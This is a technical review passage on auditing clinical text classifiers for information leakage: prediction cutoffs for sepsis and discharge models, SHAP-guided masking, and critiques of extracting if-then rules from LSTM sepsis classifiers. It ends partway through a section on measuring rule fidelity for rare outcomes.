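A fixed prediction time fails for short stays. If a patient dies at hour 40, the 48-hour window contains the whole stay, including comfort care, and Sainsbury and colleagues do not mention excluding such patients. The auditor can avoid this by including only patients who are still in hospital at hour 48. The right prediction time also depends on the setting. In Sainsbury and colleagues' outpatient dataset, the 48-hour analysis had only about three deaths, so they used a year of records to predict death within three years.

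For text, the larger weakness is that a plan or a diagnosis written on the first evening passes the filter. After routine surgery, that may be when staff make the decision the model is trying to predict. (Staged disclosure, a version of the fixed cut for prompted models, has the same weakness. Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, reveal each of 188 respiratory cases in three steps, so that a model can use only the evidence available so far.)

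### Cutting before clinicians act

A sepsis warning is most useful if it comes before staff suspect sepsis, and that moment differs from patient to patient. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial logistic regression that many US hospitals use, on 77,582 hospitalizations in Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The model reads structured data and updates its score every 20 minutes. As a proxy for when staff first suspected sepsis, they used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, that order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

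| Scores counted up to | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Sepsis criteria met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| First relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the model did no better than chance before clinicians acted. It may have been relying on their decisions, since its inputs included antibiotics, but it also had less data at that point. Septic patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first relevant order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that excluded orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from predicting earlier, and the rest from its dependence on what clinicians did.

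The scoring method, which uses each hospitalization's highest score before the cut-off, may also have lowered the result. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within about five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. If many of the patients without sepsis had no relevant order, their scores had days to reach a high value.

Epic has since released a version that hospitals can train on their own data, and it does much better on this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made up to the Sepsis-3 time and 0.80 to 0.90 for those made up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For the cases it caught, the median warning before that order ranged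 from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Because the alerts were live, they could have helped make the model's predictions correct. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are half of the Sepsis-3 label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier rates.

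Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by hiding the scores from staff. Over 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system, the new version of the model had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3. A cutoff at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC, but a cutoff at the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. The result of an audit with only one of these cutoffs would therefore have depended on which order the auditor chose.

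Even the drop to 0.75 is hard to interpret, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure tends to rise when a larger share of patients have the disease, so the cut probably changed which patients were included. Yang and colleagues warn that a before-and-after difference therefore does not measure how much a model relies on clinicians' judgement. They recommend naming the cut-off event in advance and repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives.

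Letting the model read notes up to the label time would be too generous, because clinicians may decide to treat hours earlier. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alarm two hours before onset would count as early but come about five hours after the average time these clinicians would have started treatment.

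This cut misses suspicion that has not yet led to an order. A worried nurse takes the temperature more often, so the extra readings reflect her judgement. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity performed nearly as well as published models based on full records. Notes reveal suspicion more openly, in phrases such as "looks unwell, will keep a close eye."

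A text model therefore needs this test at least as much as the Epic model does. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* includes a version that counts how many septic patients the model flags before the first antibiotic order. It also separates out the patients who had neither sepsis screening nor a blood culture ordered within 30 minutes of triage.

### Deleting listed phrases

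Researchers can delete revealing sentences that get past the time filters. Feng and colleagues found very few notes from before the onset of SIRS, so they extended the window to 24 hours after onset. This made revealing sentences more likely, and they removed every sentence that mentioned "sepsis" or "septic". This method removes "likely septic" but not "cultures sent, started piperacillin", which can also reveal that clinicians suspected an infection. With these filters, their model had an AUROC of 0.75 for sepsis.

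Cho and colleagues used the model to help choose which words to delete. Their November 2026 study covers 1,956 stays for planned spine surgery at one academic hospital. The task was to predict which patients would go home the day after the operation, as happened in 438 stays. For those stays, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they dropped all notes from the day before discharge onwards.

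They then fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a BERT encoder pretrained on clinical text, and used SHAP to see which tokens most influenced its predictions. SHAP scores each token by averaging how much it changes the prediction when added to different subsets of the other tokens. In an invented example, the model gives a 20% chance of next-day discharge with "home" and "tomorrow" both hidden, 30% with only "home" visible, 50% with only "tomorrow" visible, and 80% with both. Adding "tomorrow" raises the prediction by 30 points when "home" is hidden and by 50 when it is visible, so the SHAP value of "tomorrow" is the average, 40 points. The same calculation gives "home" 20 points, and the two values add up to the full 60-point rise.

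The tokens with the highest values included "discharge", "dc" (short for discharge) and phrases about imminent release. The timestamp filter had not removed any of them.

Cho and colleagues masked tokens that were on a prepared list of discharge terms and had among the highest average absolute SHAP values over the training notes. They replaced each one with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, then retrained the same model on the masked notes. They left the test notes unchanged.

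| Model | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.093 |
| After masking | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.071 |
| Structured data only (LightGBM) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.042 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The retrained model made fewer confident predictions of discharge and its probabilities were more accurate, but it identified fewer of the patients who left. Masking did not consistently improve discrimination, and in this table the AUROC fell slightly. Cho and colleagues consider that acceptable in exchange for removing invalid cues. They also report that SHAP values shifted from discharge words to descriptions of the patient's condition, but they give no figures.

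The best model in the table read no notes at all. It relied mainly on procedure codes and demographics, which is plausible, since the type of operation has a lot to do with how long a patient stays. (This assumes that the codes were in the record by the evening of surgery.)

### Checking the discharge experiment

The filter treats short and long stays differently. Counting the day of surgery as day 0, it works out like this:

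| Patient leaves on | Notes kept | Gap between last note and discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Day 0 | 1 day |
| Day 2 | Day 0 | 2 days |
| Day 5 | Days 0 to 3 | 2 days |

Staff are most likely to write "home tomorrow" on the day before discharge. The filter keeps that day's notes for every patient who left on day 1 and removes them for everyone else, so it may have created part of the link between discharge wording and the label that Cho and colleagues later found with SHAP. Notes from later days of a long stay would add another cue, since "postoperative day 3" can only come from a patient who did not go home on day 1. Cho and colleagues also describe their inputs as operative-day notes. If they used only those, the window was the same for every patient and this objection does not apply, but the filter as stated allows later notes.

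Either way, a hospital could not apply this filter in practice, because it depends on the discharge date. Using the same cut-off for every patient, such as 18:00 on the day of surgery, would avoid both problems.

The masking is also incomplete. In the paper's example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only the word "tomorrow". "Home" remains even though it is on the list of discharge terms. The paper does not explain why, but a word must also have a high enough average SHAP value to be masked, and presumably "home" did not. The word also appears in phrases like "home medications" and "lives at home", which have little to do with discharge, so its average over all notes could easily be low even though it reveals much more in this one. A reader can still guess the missing word, and perhaps BERT can too, since it learned language partly by filling in masked words. Cho and colleagues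 concede that a model may infer masked content from context.

The lower recall could also come from the masks, which appear in the training notes but not in the test notes. If masks were more common in the notes of patients who left early, the model could have learned to treat them as a sign of discharge, and it would then predict fewer discharges on test notes without them. Cho and colleagues mention that masks could become predictive, but they did not test the effect of masking randomly chosen words, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart. The fall in recall also involves few patients. It amounts to eight to ten on sets the size of those in the group's other study, which has 70 next-day discharges in its validation set and 88 in its test set.

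The other study, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, February 2026), combined 627 structured features with 10,000 word and word-pair features from the notes. Its three data splits again add up to 1,956 patients. Its word list includes "dispo", "overnight" and "by morning". The list covers "tomorrow" only near terms such as "discharge" or "go home", to leave out harmless uses like "repeat X-ray tomorrow".

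Before the SHAP-guided masking, the best of four classifiers had a recall of 0.82 on the validation set. Afterwards, three of the four, including that one, never predicted discharge at the usual threshold of 0.5, and the fourth identified only 9% of discharged patients. AUROCs were still around 0.9, so the models could still rank patients, and a lower threshold would have restored some discharge predictions. Cho and colleagues present this as a warning that masking can make a model predict discharge too rarely to be useful.

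The results may have another explanation. A classifier that predicts "stays" for every patient is right as often as patients stay. These three were right 96% of the time, which implies that about 4% of patients were discharged the next day, compared with 22% (70 of 313) in the unmasked validation set. The two sets of results therefore cannot describe the same patients with the same labels.

The difference also casts doubt on the apparent gain in calibration, where the best classifier's Brier score fell from 0.09 to 0.02. Predicting the average risk *p* for every patient gives a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.17 at 22% and 0.04 at 4%. The classifier's scores are both about half of these, so the improvement could come entirely from discharges being rarer. The November results are safer to rely on.

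### Whether a plan counts as evidence

Cho and colleagues accept that some of the language they masked may be legitimate clinical planning, which their method cannot fully separate from leakage. No method could separate the two from the words alone, because whether a phrase counts as leakage depends on what the prediction is for.

When a bed manager wants to know at 18:00 how many beds will be free tomorrow, the surgeon's plan is probably the best evidence. Masking it would only make the forecast worse, although a keyword search might do as well as a neural network if the plan is left in. A tool that advises surgeons on who is fit to leave would be repeating the surgeon's own opinion if it read the plan. If the hospital runs the model at noon, before anyone has written a plan, its accuracy on evening notes does not show how well it will perform.

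### Searching for stated diagnoses

Before deleting anything, the auditor can search the allowed notes for the diagnosis, its abbreviations and its usual treatments, and read a sample of the hits to see what each one means. For example, "no sign of sepsis", "mother died of sepsis" and "?sepsis" all contain the word, but none confirms that the patient has sepsis. The search shows how often the answer is already in the input. Rules extracted from the classifier can then show whether it uses such mentions.

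A search also shows when staff first recorded a suspicion, and that time can serve as a cut-off. Yang and colleagues consider documented suspicion closer to the moment of recognition than an order or a treatment, but they caution that staff document it inconsistently and often late, and that automatic extraction makes mistakes.

Notes can reveal a diagnosis even when a search for its name finds nothing. For example, "started piperacillin" implies an infection. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, has a similar limit because it counts only explicit reliance on later evidence, so it treats the count as a lower bound.

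### One stay, three prediction tasks

In this invented stay, a 67-year-old woman undergoes planned spine surgery on a Monday. A doctor orders blood cultures at 9:05 on Tuesday, and the patient leaves for a rehabilitation unit at 11:00 the following Monday. The columns show which notes a model may read for a bed forecast on the first evening, for the last sepsis warning before the culture order, and for predicting death within 30 days of discharge.

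| Note and time of filing | Home tomorrow? (Mon 18:00) | Sepsis? (Tue 9:00) | Death within 30 days? (next Mon 11:00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 7:10, admission history: diabetes, back pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mon 13:40, operation report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mon 17:30, surgeon: "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tue 6:20, nurse: "38.4, pulse 112, wound warm, doctor informed" | No | Yes, with a second analysis | Yes |
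| Tue 10:30, doctor, about the 8:00 round: "?sepsis, send cultures" | No | No | Yes |
| Sun 15:00, social worker: "Rehab bed confirmed for Monday" | No | No | Yes |
| Wed after leaving, discharge summary: "Sepsis from wound infection" | No | No | No |

The bed forecast keeps the surgeon's sentence as input, although the sentence turns out to be wrong. If the hospital wanted advice for the surgeon instead, the prediction time would move to about 14:00, after the operation report and before the evening note. The hour has to be the same for every patient, no matter when she left the hospital.

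For the sepsis warning, the doctor's note describes a round an hour before the prediction but was filed after it, so a filter on filing time excludes the note while a filter on event time would not. The nurse's note contains real signs of illness but also suggests that she was already worried. It belongs in the main analysis, but the auditor should repeat the test with a cut-off just before 6:20. Patients without sepsis need a comparable cut-off, which the auditor could set by matching each septic patient with others who were still in hospital at the same hour of their stay.

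The model may use the sepsis diagnosis for the 30-day prediction, because the outcome has not happened yet and whoever arranges the patient's follow-up care would know about the infection. It may not use the discharge summary, because nobody had filed it when she left. The model could use the summary if the doctor had signed it on Monday morning.

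## Extracting if-then rules from a trained classifier

An auditor can check whether a classifier uses the diagnoses stated in its notes by extracting if-then rules from the trained network and reading them. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) mentions two older ways of getting such rules. One sorts the activity of the network's hidden units into discrete states and builds rules from those states. The other trains a rule learner to give the same answers as the network, without using the network's internal activity.

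Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, extracted if-then rules from sepsis classifiers trained on MIMIC-III notes. Their rule learner imitates the network's predictions but also uses information about which words influenced those predictions. They published the work a year later as *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers* (2021). An earlier version, *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018), worked only for networks that ignore word order.

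The classifiers were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a note one word at a time and update a running summary. LSTMs are an older design than BERT, and these had no pretraining, so their accuracy doesn't show how accurate current models would be. The extraction method is less dated because it needs only gradients, which researchers can also compute for BERT.

### From word scores to rules

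An LSTM represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Once the network has classified a note, software can compute a gradient for each of these numbers, which is the rate at which the predicted class's score would change if the number rose slightly. A word with 100 numbers has 100 gradients, far too many to interpret one by one. The method therefore reduces them to a single importance score and builds rules from the scores in five steps:

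1. Score the words. Multiply each number in a word's embedding by its gradient and add up the products.
2. Average the words into skipgrams. A skipgram is a short sequence of words, in their original order, that may leave out some of the words in between. Here it has one to four words and skips at most two. Its importance is the average of its words' scores.
3. Keep the strongest. Each note keeps the 50 skipgrams with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. The 5,000 skipgrams with the highest total importance over all training notes form a shared vocabulary.
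4. Round the scores to five levels: ++ and + for high and low positive importance, −− and − for high and low negative importance, and 0 for a skipgram that is absent from the note.
5. Learn the rules. A program called PART receives these levels for every training note, together with the network's prediction, and looks for rules that reproduce the prediction. The true label plays no part.

PART produces a decision list, an ordered series of if-then rules. It grows part of a decision tree, turns one branch into a rule, sets aside the notes that the rule covers, and repeats this on the rest. A new note gets the label given by the first rule it matches.

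The group's poster, *Rule induction for global explanation of neural classifiers*, illustrates the method with the sentence "no signs of infection found". The example below uses invented numbers, and each embedding has only two. The network has predicted "not septic".

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
| signs | (1, −1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
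| of | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| infection | (1, 2) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
| found | (1, 1) | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2 |

The skipgram "no infection" leaves out "signs of" and scores (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. The full phrase "no signs of infection" scores 1.5 / 4, or about 0.38, because two of its words contribute almost nothing. If the boundary between low and high importance is 0.5, "no infection" gets ++, "no signs of infection" gets + and "found" gets −. PART then receives these levels for the note, along with the answer "not septic". If many notes have this pattern, it may produce the rule "if *no infection* = ++, predict not septic".

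Multiplying the gradient by a word's embedding estimates how much the network's score would fall if that embedding were set to zero. The estimate would be exact if the score were a linear function of the embeddings, but real networks are not linear. Sushil and colleagues also tried summing the gradients alone and summing their squares, though squaring loses the sign.

Skipgrams make the rules easier to read. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* notes that word-by-word scores fail to capture multi-word terms such as "chronic kidney disease". Such scores also fail to capture negation. When Sushil and colleagues used only single words, one rule predicted "not septic" if "no" had high importance and three other conditions held, but it didn't show what "no" referred to. Skipgrams hardly changed the rules' fidelity in their study.

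A skipgram's score is an average, so a phrase can score well because of one word. The shared vocabulary depends on total importance over all notes, so it favours wording that recurs exactly, such as template headings. Doctors rarely describe patients in identical words, so the method is more likely to put a template phrase in a rule than an equally influential observation from a doctor.

### A test with a known labelling rule

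An extracted rule is hard to judge when nobody knows what the network has learned, so Sushil and colleagues built artificial notes whose labels followed a rule they wrote, based on sepsis screening guidelines. They took short sentences from MIMIC-III and assembled 50,000 documents, each with one sentence about an infection, six about signs such as tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) or altered mental status, and ten unrelated sentences. Another 20,000 documents each had 17 unrelated sentences.

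A document counted as septic if its infection term and at least two of the six signs were not negated. A program called CLAMP marked which terms were negated, and its mistakes added some realistic noise. This rule classified 49% of the documents as septic.

They trained four LSTMs of different sizes. For each test document, they counted the terms the labelling rule depended on, took the same number of top-scoring words, and measured the overlap between the two sets. They ran PART a second time without gradients, giving it only the presence or absence of the most frequent skipgrams. Fidelity is the macro F1 between the rules' predictions and the network's on test documents.

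| Hidden units / embedding size | Accuracy | Overlap with intended terms | Fidelity with gradients | Fidelity without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 96.5% | just over 25% | 98.9% (32 rules) | 75.7% (63 rules) |
| 100 / 50 | 95.5% | 35.4% | 99.5% (13 rules) | 77.7% (60 rules) |
| 50 / 100 | 92.0% | 50.2% | 99.97% (2 rules) | 83.2% (26 rules) |
| 50 / 50 | 92.4% | 36.1% | 98.2% (49 rules) | 84.3% (46 rules) |

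(The top overlap figure comes from the statement in the paper that 50.2% is nearly twice as high.)

The most accurate network relied least on the intended terms. Sushil and colleagues conclude that it did better by using other words, which would make it an example of high accuracy from the wrong evidence. They also point out that their list of intended terms leaves out punctuation, which helps show where a negation ends, and includes unnecessary words, such as "signs" and "of" in "no signs of infection". The other two networks differ by three points in accuracy but have almost the same overlap with the intended terms, so the link between higher accuracy and less reliance on those terms is weaker than the extreme cases suggest.

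One rule from the most accurate network predicts sepsis if "infection", "hyperglycemia" and "altered" all have high importance and phrases such as "no infection" are absent. This resembles the labelling rule, which requires one infection and two signs, but a network could do well without having learned to count signs. Every document with keywords mentions all six signs, so in most of them at least two are probably not negated, and the label then depends mainly on whether the infection is negated. An even cruder rule, which calls a document septic if it has any keywords, would be right on about 78% of documents (34,300 septic ones and the 20,000 without keywords, out of 70,000).

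Another rule from the same network predicts "not septic" if "tachypnea" (fast breathing), "meningitis", "urinary tract", "endocarditis" and "hyperglycemia" are all at level 0. It covers 16,015 training documents. The training set contains 80% of all documents, so it should include about 16,000 of the 20,000 without keywords, and these are evidently the documents the rule covers.

The rule should have needed only one condition, "tachypnea is absent", rather than five, because every document with keywords contains a sentence about tachypnea. It probably needed more because level 0 does not always mean absent. Each note keeps only 50 skipgrams, so a word that is in the note but ranks lower probably also gets a 0. An auditor should therefore read "= 0" as "absent or not among the most important phrases".

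A more general limitation of the artificial data is that when an extracted rule does not match the labelling rule, the comparison does not show whether the network learned something else or the extraction went wrong. A match suggests that both the network and the extraction probably worked.

### Two sepsis classifiers

Sushil and colleagues then trained larger LSTMs on real notes, using billing codes for sepsis, severe sepsis and septic shock as the label. One classifier took the last discharge note as input, and the other took the last note of any other type except social work, rehabilitation and nutrition notes.

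| | Discharge notes | Other notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 58,028 | 52,691 |
| Septic according to the codes | 10% | 9% |
| Network's macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Network's F1 for sepsis | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fidelity of rules with gradients | 97.9% (16 rules) | 77.3% (196 rules) |
| Fidelity of rules without gradients | 61.7% (825 rules) | no result after several weeks |

The paper describes these as one note per patient, but they are probably one per hospital stay. If so, a patient with several stays could appear in both the training and the test set, and the paper does not mention keeping such stays together. MIMIC-III covers over 58,000 admissions of over 45,000 patients, according to *Early Recognition of Sepsis with Gaussian Process Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2019).

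Both classifiers work at the end of the stay, so they could help a hospital find past cases but could not serve as an early warning.

The discharge classifier can have a low F1 while its rules have very high fidelity, because rules that match a network's predictions also reproduce its mistakes. In the same paper, the rules extracted from a movie-review classifier agreed with the network at a macro F1 of 80% and gave the correct label for 71% of the reviews, while the network was right on 84%.

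For the other notes, the rules are a poor substitute for the network. A list of 196 rules is hard to check, and at 77.3% fidelity it misses some of the network's behaviour, so the network may be using a suspicious heading that no rule mentions. Sushil and colleagues attribute the lower fidelity to a more complex classifier. The notes are also more varied, so they are harder to cover with 5,000 skipgrams.

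### "Sepsis major surgical"

The paper prints two of the 16 rules for discharge notes:

- If *sepsis major surgical* = ++, predict septic (209/209).
- If *complaint : sepsis* = 0 and *chief hypotension major* = ++, predict septic (169/169).

Neither phrase is normal English, and a reader might take the first one for a complication of major surgery. The format of the notes suggests something else. Pal, Bahrainian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Summarization of Electronic Health Records*, reproduce the general template of a MIMIC-III discharge summary, in which the heading "Major Surgical or Invasive Procedure:" comes directly after the chief complaint, the patient's reason for seeking care. An invented note might contain these lines:

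> Chief Complaint:
> Sepsis
> Major Surgical or Invasive Procedure:
> None

Without the line breaks, this reads "chief complaint : sepsis major surgical or invasive procedure : none". The phrase in the first rule joins the end of the complaint to the start of the next heading. The second rule works the same way for a patient who came in with hypotension (low blood pressure). The word "complaint" and a colon separate "chief" from "hypotension", and these are the two permitted skips.

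The first rule picks out notes that give sepsis as the reason for admission. Sushil and colleagues also read it as a direct mention of sepsis, and they suggest removing such mentions before training a new model. A chief complaint of sepsis is good evidence when counting past cases, but its presence in the note meant the model did not have to recognise sepsis from symptoms.

The rule does not show whether the network relies on the heading. The importance of the phrase is the average over its three words, so "sepsis" could account for all of it. If so, "major surgical" only marks where the word appeared, and the network should behave the same way at a hospital with a different template. If the network has learned the whole phrase, its predictions could change when another heading follows the complaint.

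A word's position in the note may also matter. These LSTMs process each note in both directions, and the backward pass reaches the chief complaint, at the top of the note, shortly before the network makes its prediction. That might make words at the top easier to use than words in the middle, but the paper does not test this.

The second rule is more interesting medically, because hypotension is a sign of septic shock. But hypotension is also a sign of bleeding, dehydration and heart failure, so a network that called every such patient septic would often be wrong. The rule's other condition, that "complaint : sepsis" is absent, seems redundant, because if "hypotension" comes directly after "complaint :", "sepsis" can't. PART builds a rule from a branch of a tree and may keep an unneeded condition from higher up the branch. An extracted rule can therefore include conditions that don't affect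 the network's output.

Similar phrases could turn up in newer data. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) divided 300,720 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries into sections. They found the order of the sections consistent enough to identify headings that de-identification had partly erased. The chief complaint was filled in for 98.5% of admissions and the procedures section for 53.1%.

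### What 209 out of 209 means

The paper defines the numbers in brackets as how many examples a rule covers and how many of those are "correct". Because PART learned from the network's predictions, the count appears to mean that the network classified all 209 notes as septic. It doesn't show how many of the patients had the billing code, let alone how many had sepsis.

The group's 2018 poster, *Rule induction for global explanation of neural nets*, gives a rule for a different network that predicts death in hospital if the note mentions a physical examination and "pregnancy with medical condition". The rule matched the network's output in 221 of 222 cases, but no doctor would accept it as a description of dying patients. The inputs were medical concepts that software had recognised in the notes, so the pregnancies may be recognition errors.

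The two printed sepsis rules also cover few notes. If the counts refer to training notes, as they do for the artificial data, the rules cover 378 of about 46,000 notes. About 4,600 of the 46,000 are septic, so even if all 378 were septic, the rules would cover about 8% of the septic notes. The other 14 rules might also rely on stated diagnoses, or on something else.

In *Lessons learned from clinical language processing*, a talk from July 2020, Sushil showed two further rules. They probably come from the classifier without discharge notes, because the paper describes similar phrases for that classifier. One rule predicts sepsis if "indication endocarditis ." has high importance (34/34). This seems medically plausible because endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, can lead to sepsis. However, "indication" looks like the heading under which a doctor gives the reason for a scan,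 so the phrase records only that someone suspected endocarditis, which the scan may have ruled out.

The other rule requires "admitting sepsis" to have high importance and seven other phrases to be at level 0, among them "pmicu nursing progress" and "reason : of" (103/113). "Admitting sepsis" probably comes from a line such as "Admitting diagnosis: sepsis", so excluding discharge notes still left stated diagnoses in the data. "Pmicu nursing progress" looks like the title of a nursing note, so a rule that requires it to be missing partly sorts notes by type. Feng and colleagues were worried about note type as a cue in their sepsis study.

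Sushil and colleagues see the additional infections in this classifier's rules as a possible source of medical hypotheses. That seems premature when the phrases could equally reflect why doctors ordered tests.

### Comparing the network with a search for one word

The paper reports how many notes mention sepsis directly, which is enough to work out how well a search for the word would do as a classifier. Among the discharge notes, 70% of the septic cases and 13% of the others mention it. Among the other notes the shares are 17% and 6%. For every 1,000 notes, the rule "if the note mentions sepsis, predict septic" gives these results:

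| | Discharge notes | Other notes |
|---|---|---|
| Septic notes that mention sepsis | 70 of 100 | 15.3 of 90 |
| Remaining notes that mention sepsis | 117 of 900 | 54.6 of 910 |
| Precision of the search | 70 / 187 = 0.37 | 15.3 / 69.9 = 0.22 |
| Recall of the search | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| F1 of the search | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| F1 of the network | 0.41 | 0.27 |

On discharge notes, a search for one word outperforms the neural network. Its macro F1 is also slightly higher, at 0.70 against 0.68. The comparison is not exact, because the mention rates are rounded and cover the whole dataset, whereas the network's scores come from held-out notes. But rounding does not explain the difference, since the search still has an F1 of 0.45 with 9% septic notes and the least favourable rounding of the other rates.

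The comparison shows that an F1 of 0.41 on these notes is no evidence of medical skill, because a method with no such skill scores higher. It does not prove that the network relies on the word, since two classifiers can have similar scores and flag different patients. The extracted rules provide some evidence that the network uses stated diagnoses, and apparently it uses them badly.

The network's F1 also depends on the threshold at which it predicts sepsis. The search flags almost 19% of the notes, nearly twice the share that have sepsis. A network trained on data with few positive cases often flags too few, and a lower threshold might have raised this network's F1 above 0.49. The paper doesn't give the network's precision, recall or AUROC, so readers can't tell how much of the gap would remain at a lower threshold.

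On the other notes, the network does better than the search, so it must be using something besides the word "sepsis". That could be evidence of illness, such as a fever or a positive culture. It could also be the name of an antibiotic, the reason for a scan or the type of note. A stronger comparison would search for all of these, and an auditor can list the terms in an afternoon. If the network does no better than this broader search, there is little point in extracting rules to find out how it reasons.

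### How importance scores can give away the prediction

The condition "If *sepsis major surgical* = ++" is met when the phrase appears in the note and the network has assigned it high positive importance, so a reader cannot check it from the note alone. Applying the rule to a new patient requires running the network and computing its gradients, but running the network already produces the prediction.

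The way the scores are computed makes this worse. Sushil and colleagues take the gradient for whichever class the network predicted. Suppose the word "sepsis" raises the septic score by the same amount in two notes, and the network calls only one of them septic:

| Invented note | Effect of "sepsis" on the septic score | Prediction | Importance for the predicted class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
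| A | +0.6 | Septic | +0.6 | ++ |
| B | +0.6 | Not septic | −0.6 | −− |

In note B the word counts against the predicted class, so its importance is negative. The rule "if *sepsis* = ++, predict septic" is now right about both notes, although both contain the word and it has the same effect in each. This works because the rule learner can infer the network's prediction from the plus or minus sign. The rule leaves out whatever made the network treat the two notes differently.

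In the published examples, "altered" appears both in notes predicted septic and in notes predicted non-septic, and the sign of its importance follows the prediction. "Altered mental status" had negative importance in an artificial note that the network classified as non-septic, while the rule for septic notes requires "altered" to be at ++.

This could have inflated the fidelity figures. The rules learned without gradients had no such hint, because they used only the presence or absence of phrases. They also used the most frequent skipgrams instead of the most important ones. The gap between 61.7% and 97.9% on discharge notes could come from at least three sources: a better choice of phrases, real information about how the network weighs them, and the hint in the sign. Sushil and colleagues attribute the gap to the use of the network's parameters, but they did not separate these effects.

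The hint cannot explain everything, because the rules for the other notes also had it and their fidelity was only 77.3%. A sign helps only if a note's most important phrases are in the shared vocabulary, which is presumably less common in more varied notes.

Two further runs would help test the published fidelity figure. One would compute every score for the septic class, regardless of the prediction, so that "sepsis" got the same sign in notes A and B. The other would give PART the same 5,000 skipgrams but only their presence or absence. If fidelity stayed near 98% in both, the published figure would be sound. Other groups could do this because the code, *rnn_expl_rules* (2020), is public and its authors offer the sepsis datasets to anyone who can prove access to MIMIC-III.

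An auditor can restate each rule using only what is visible in the note, for example "if the note contains *sepsis major surgical*, predict septic". The auditor then replaces the single count in brackets with three: how many notes contain the phrase, how many of those the network calls septic, and how many of the patients had sepsis according to their charts. Suppose the network calls 209 of the notes containing the phrase septic. The rule describes the network well if the phrase occurs in 210 notes, but if it occurs in 400, the original rule was mostly a record of the network's decisions.

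### Rules that come before the model

More recent work often avoids extracting rules after training. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a large language model learns a written rulebook from labelled texts, and the rulebook then guides the training of a smaller model. The rules can have exceptions, such as one for cases where no treatment has started yet. A person can apply the rules by reading the text, which is an advantage over importance levels. However, the smaller model is still a neural network and may not follow the rulebook.

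*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* works with tables of measurements instead of text. It uses a network's internal representation to choose features and thresholds, then trains separate decision trees on them. The paper states that the rules are not approximations of the network. A hospital could test the trees and use them in place of the network, but they are not evidence of how the network makes its predictions.

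## Checking that a rule or stated reason describes the model

A readable rule extracted from a model may describe the data, or what the reader hoped to see, instead of the model. People tend to accept an explanation that looks medically sensible and to keep adjusting one that doesn't.

The choice of method can change which words appear to matter to a model. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four standard methods to score how important each word in a film-review sentence was to the same BERT classifier. One method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, two ranked it as the least important, and the fourth placed it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on people's names could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method used.

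### Agreement on rare cases

The simplest check of fidelity is to apply the rule and the model to new notes and count how often they agree. For a rare outcome, that count can be badly misleading. In this invented example, a model and a rule each sort 1,000 notes:

| | Model predicts sepsis | Model predicts no sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts sepsis | 10 | 20 |
| Rule predicts no sepsis | 30 | 940 |

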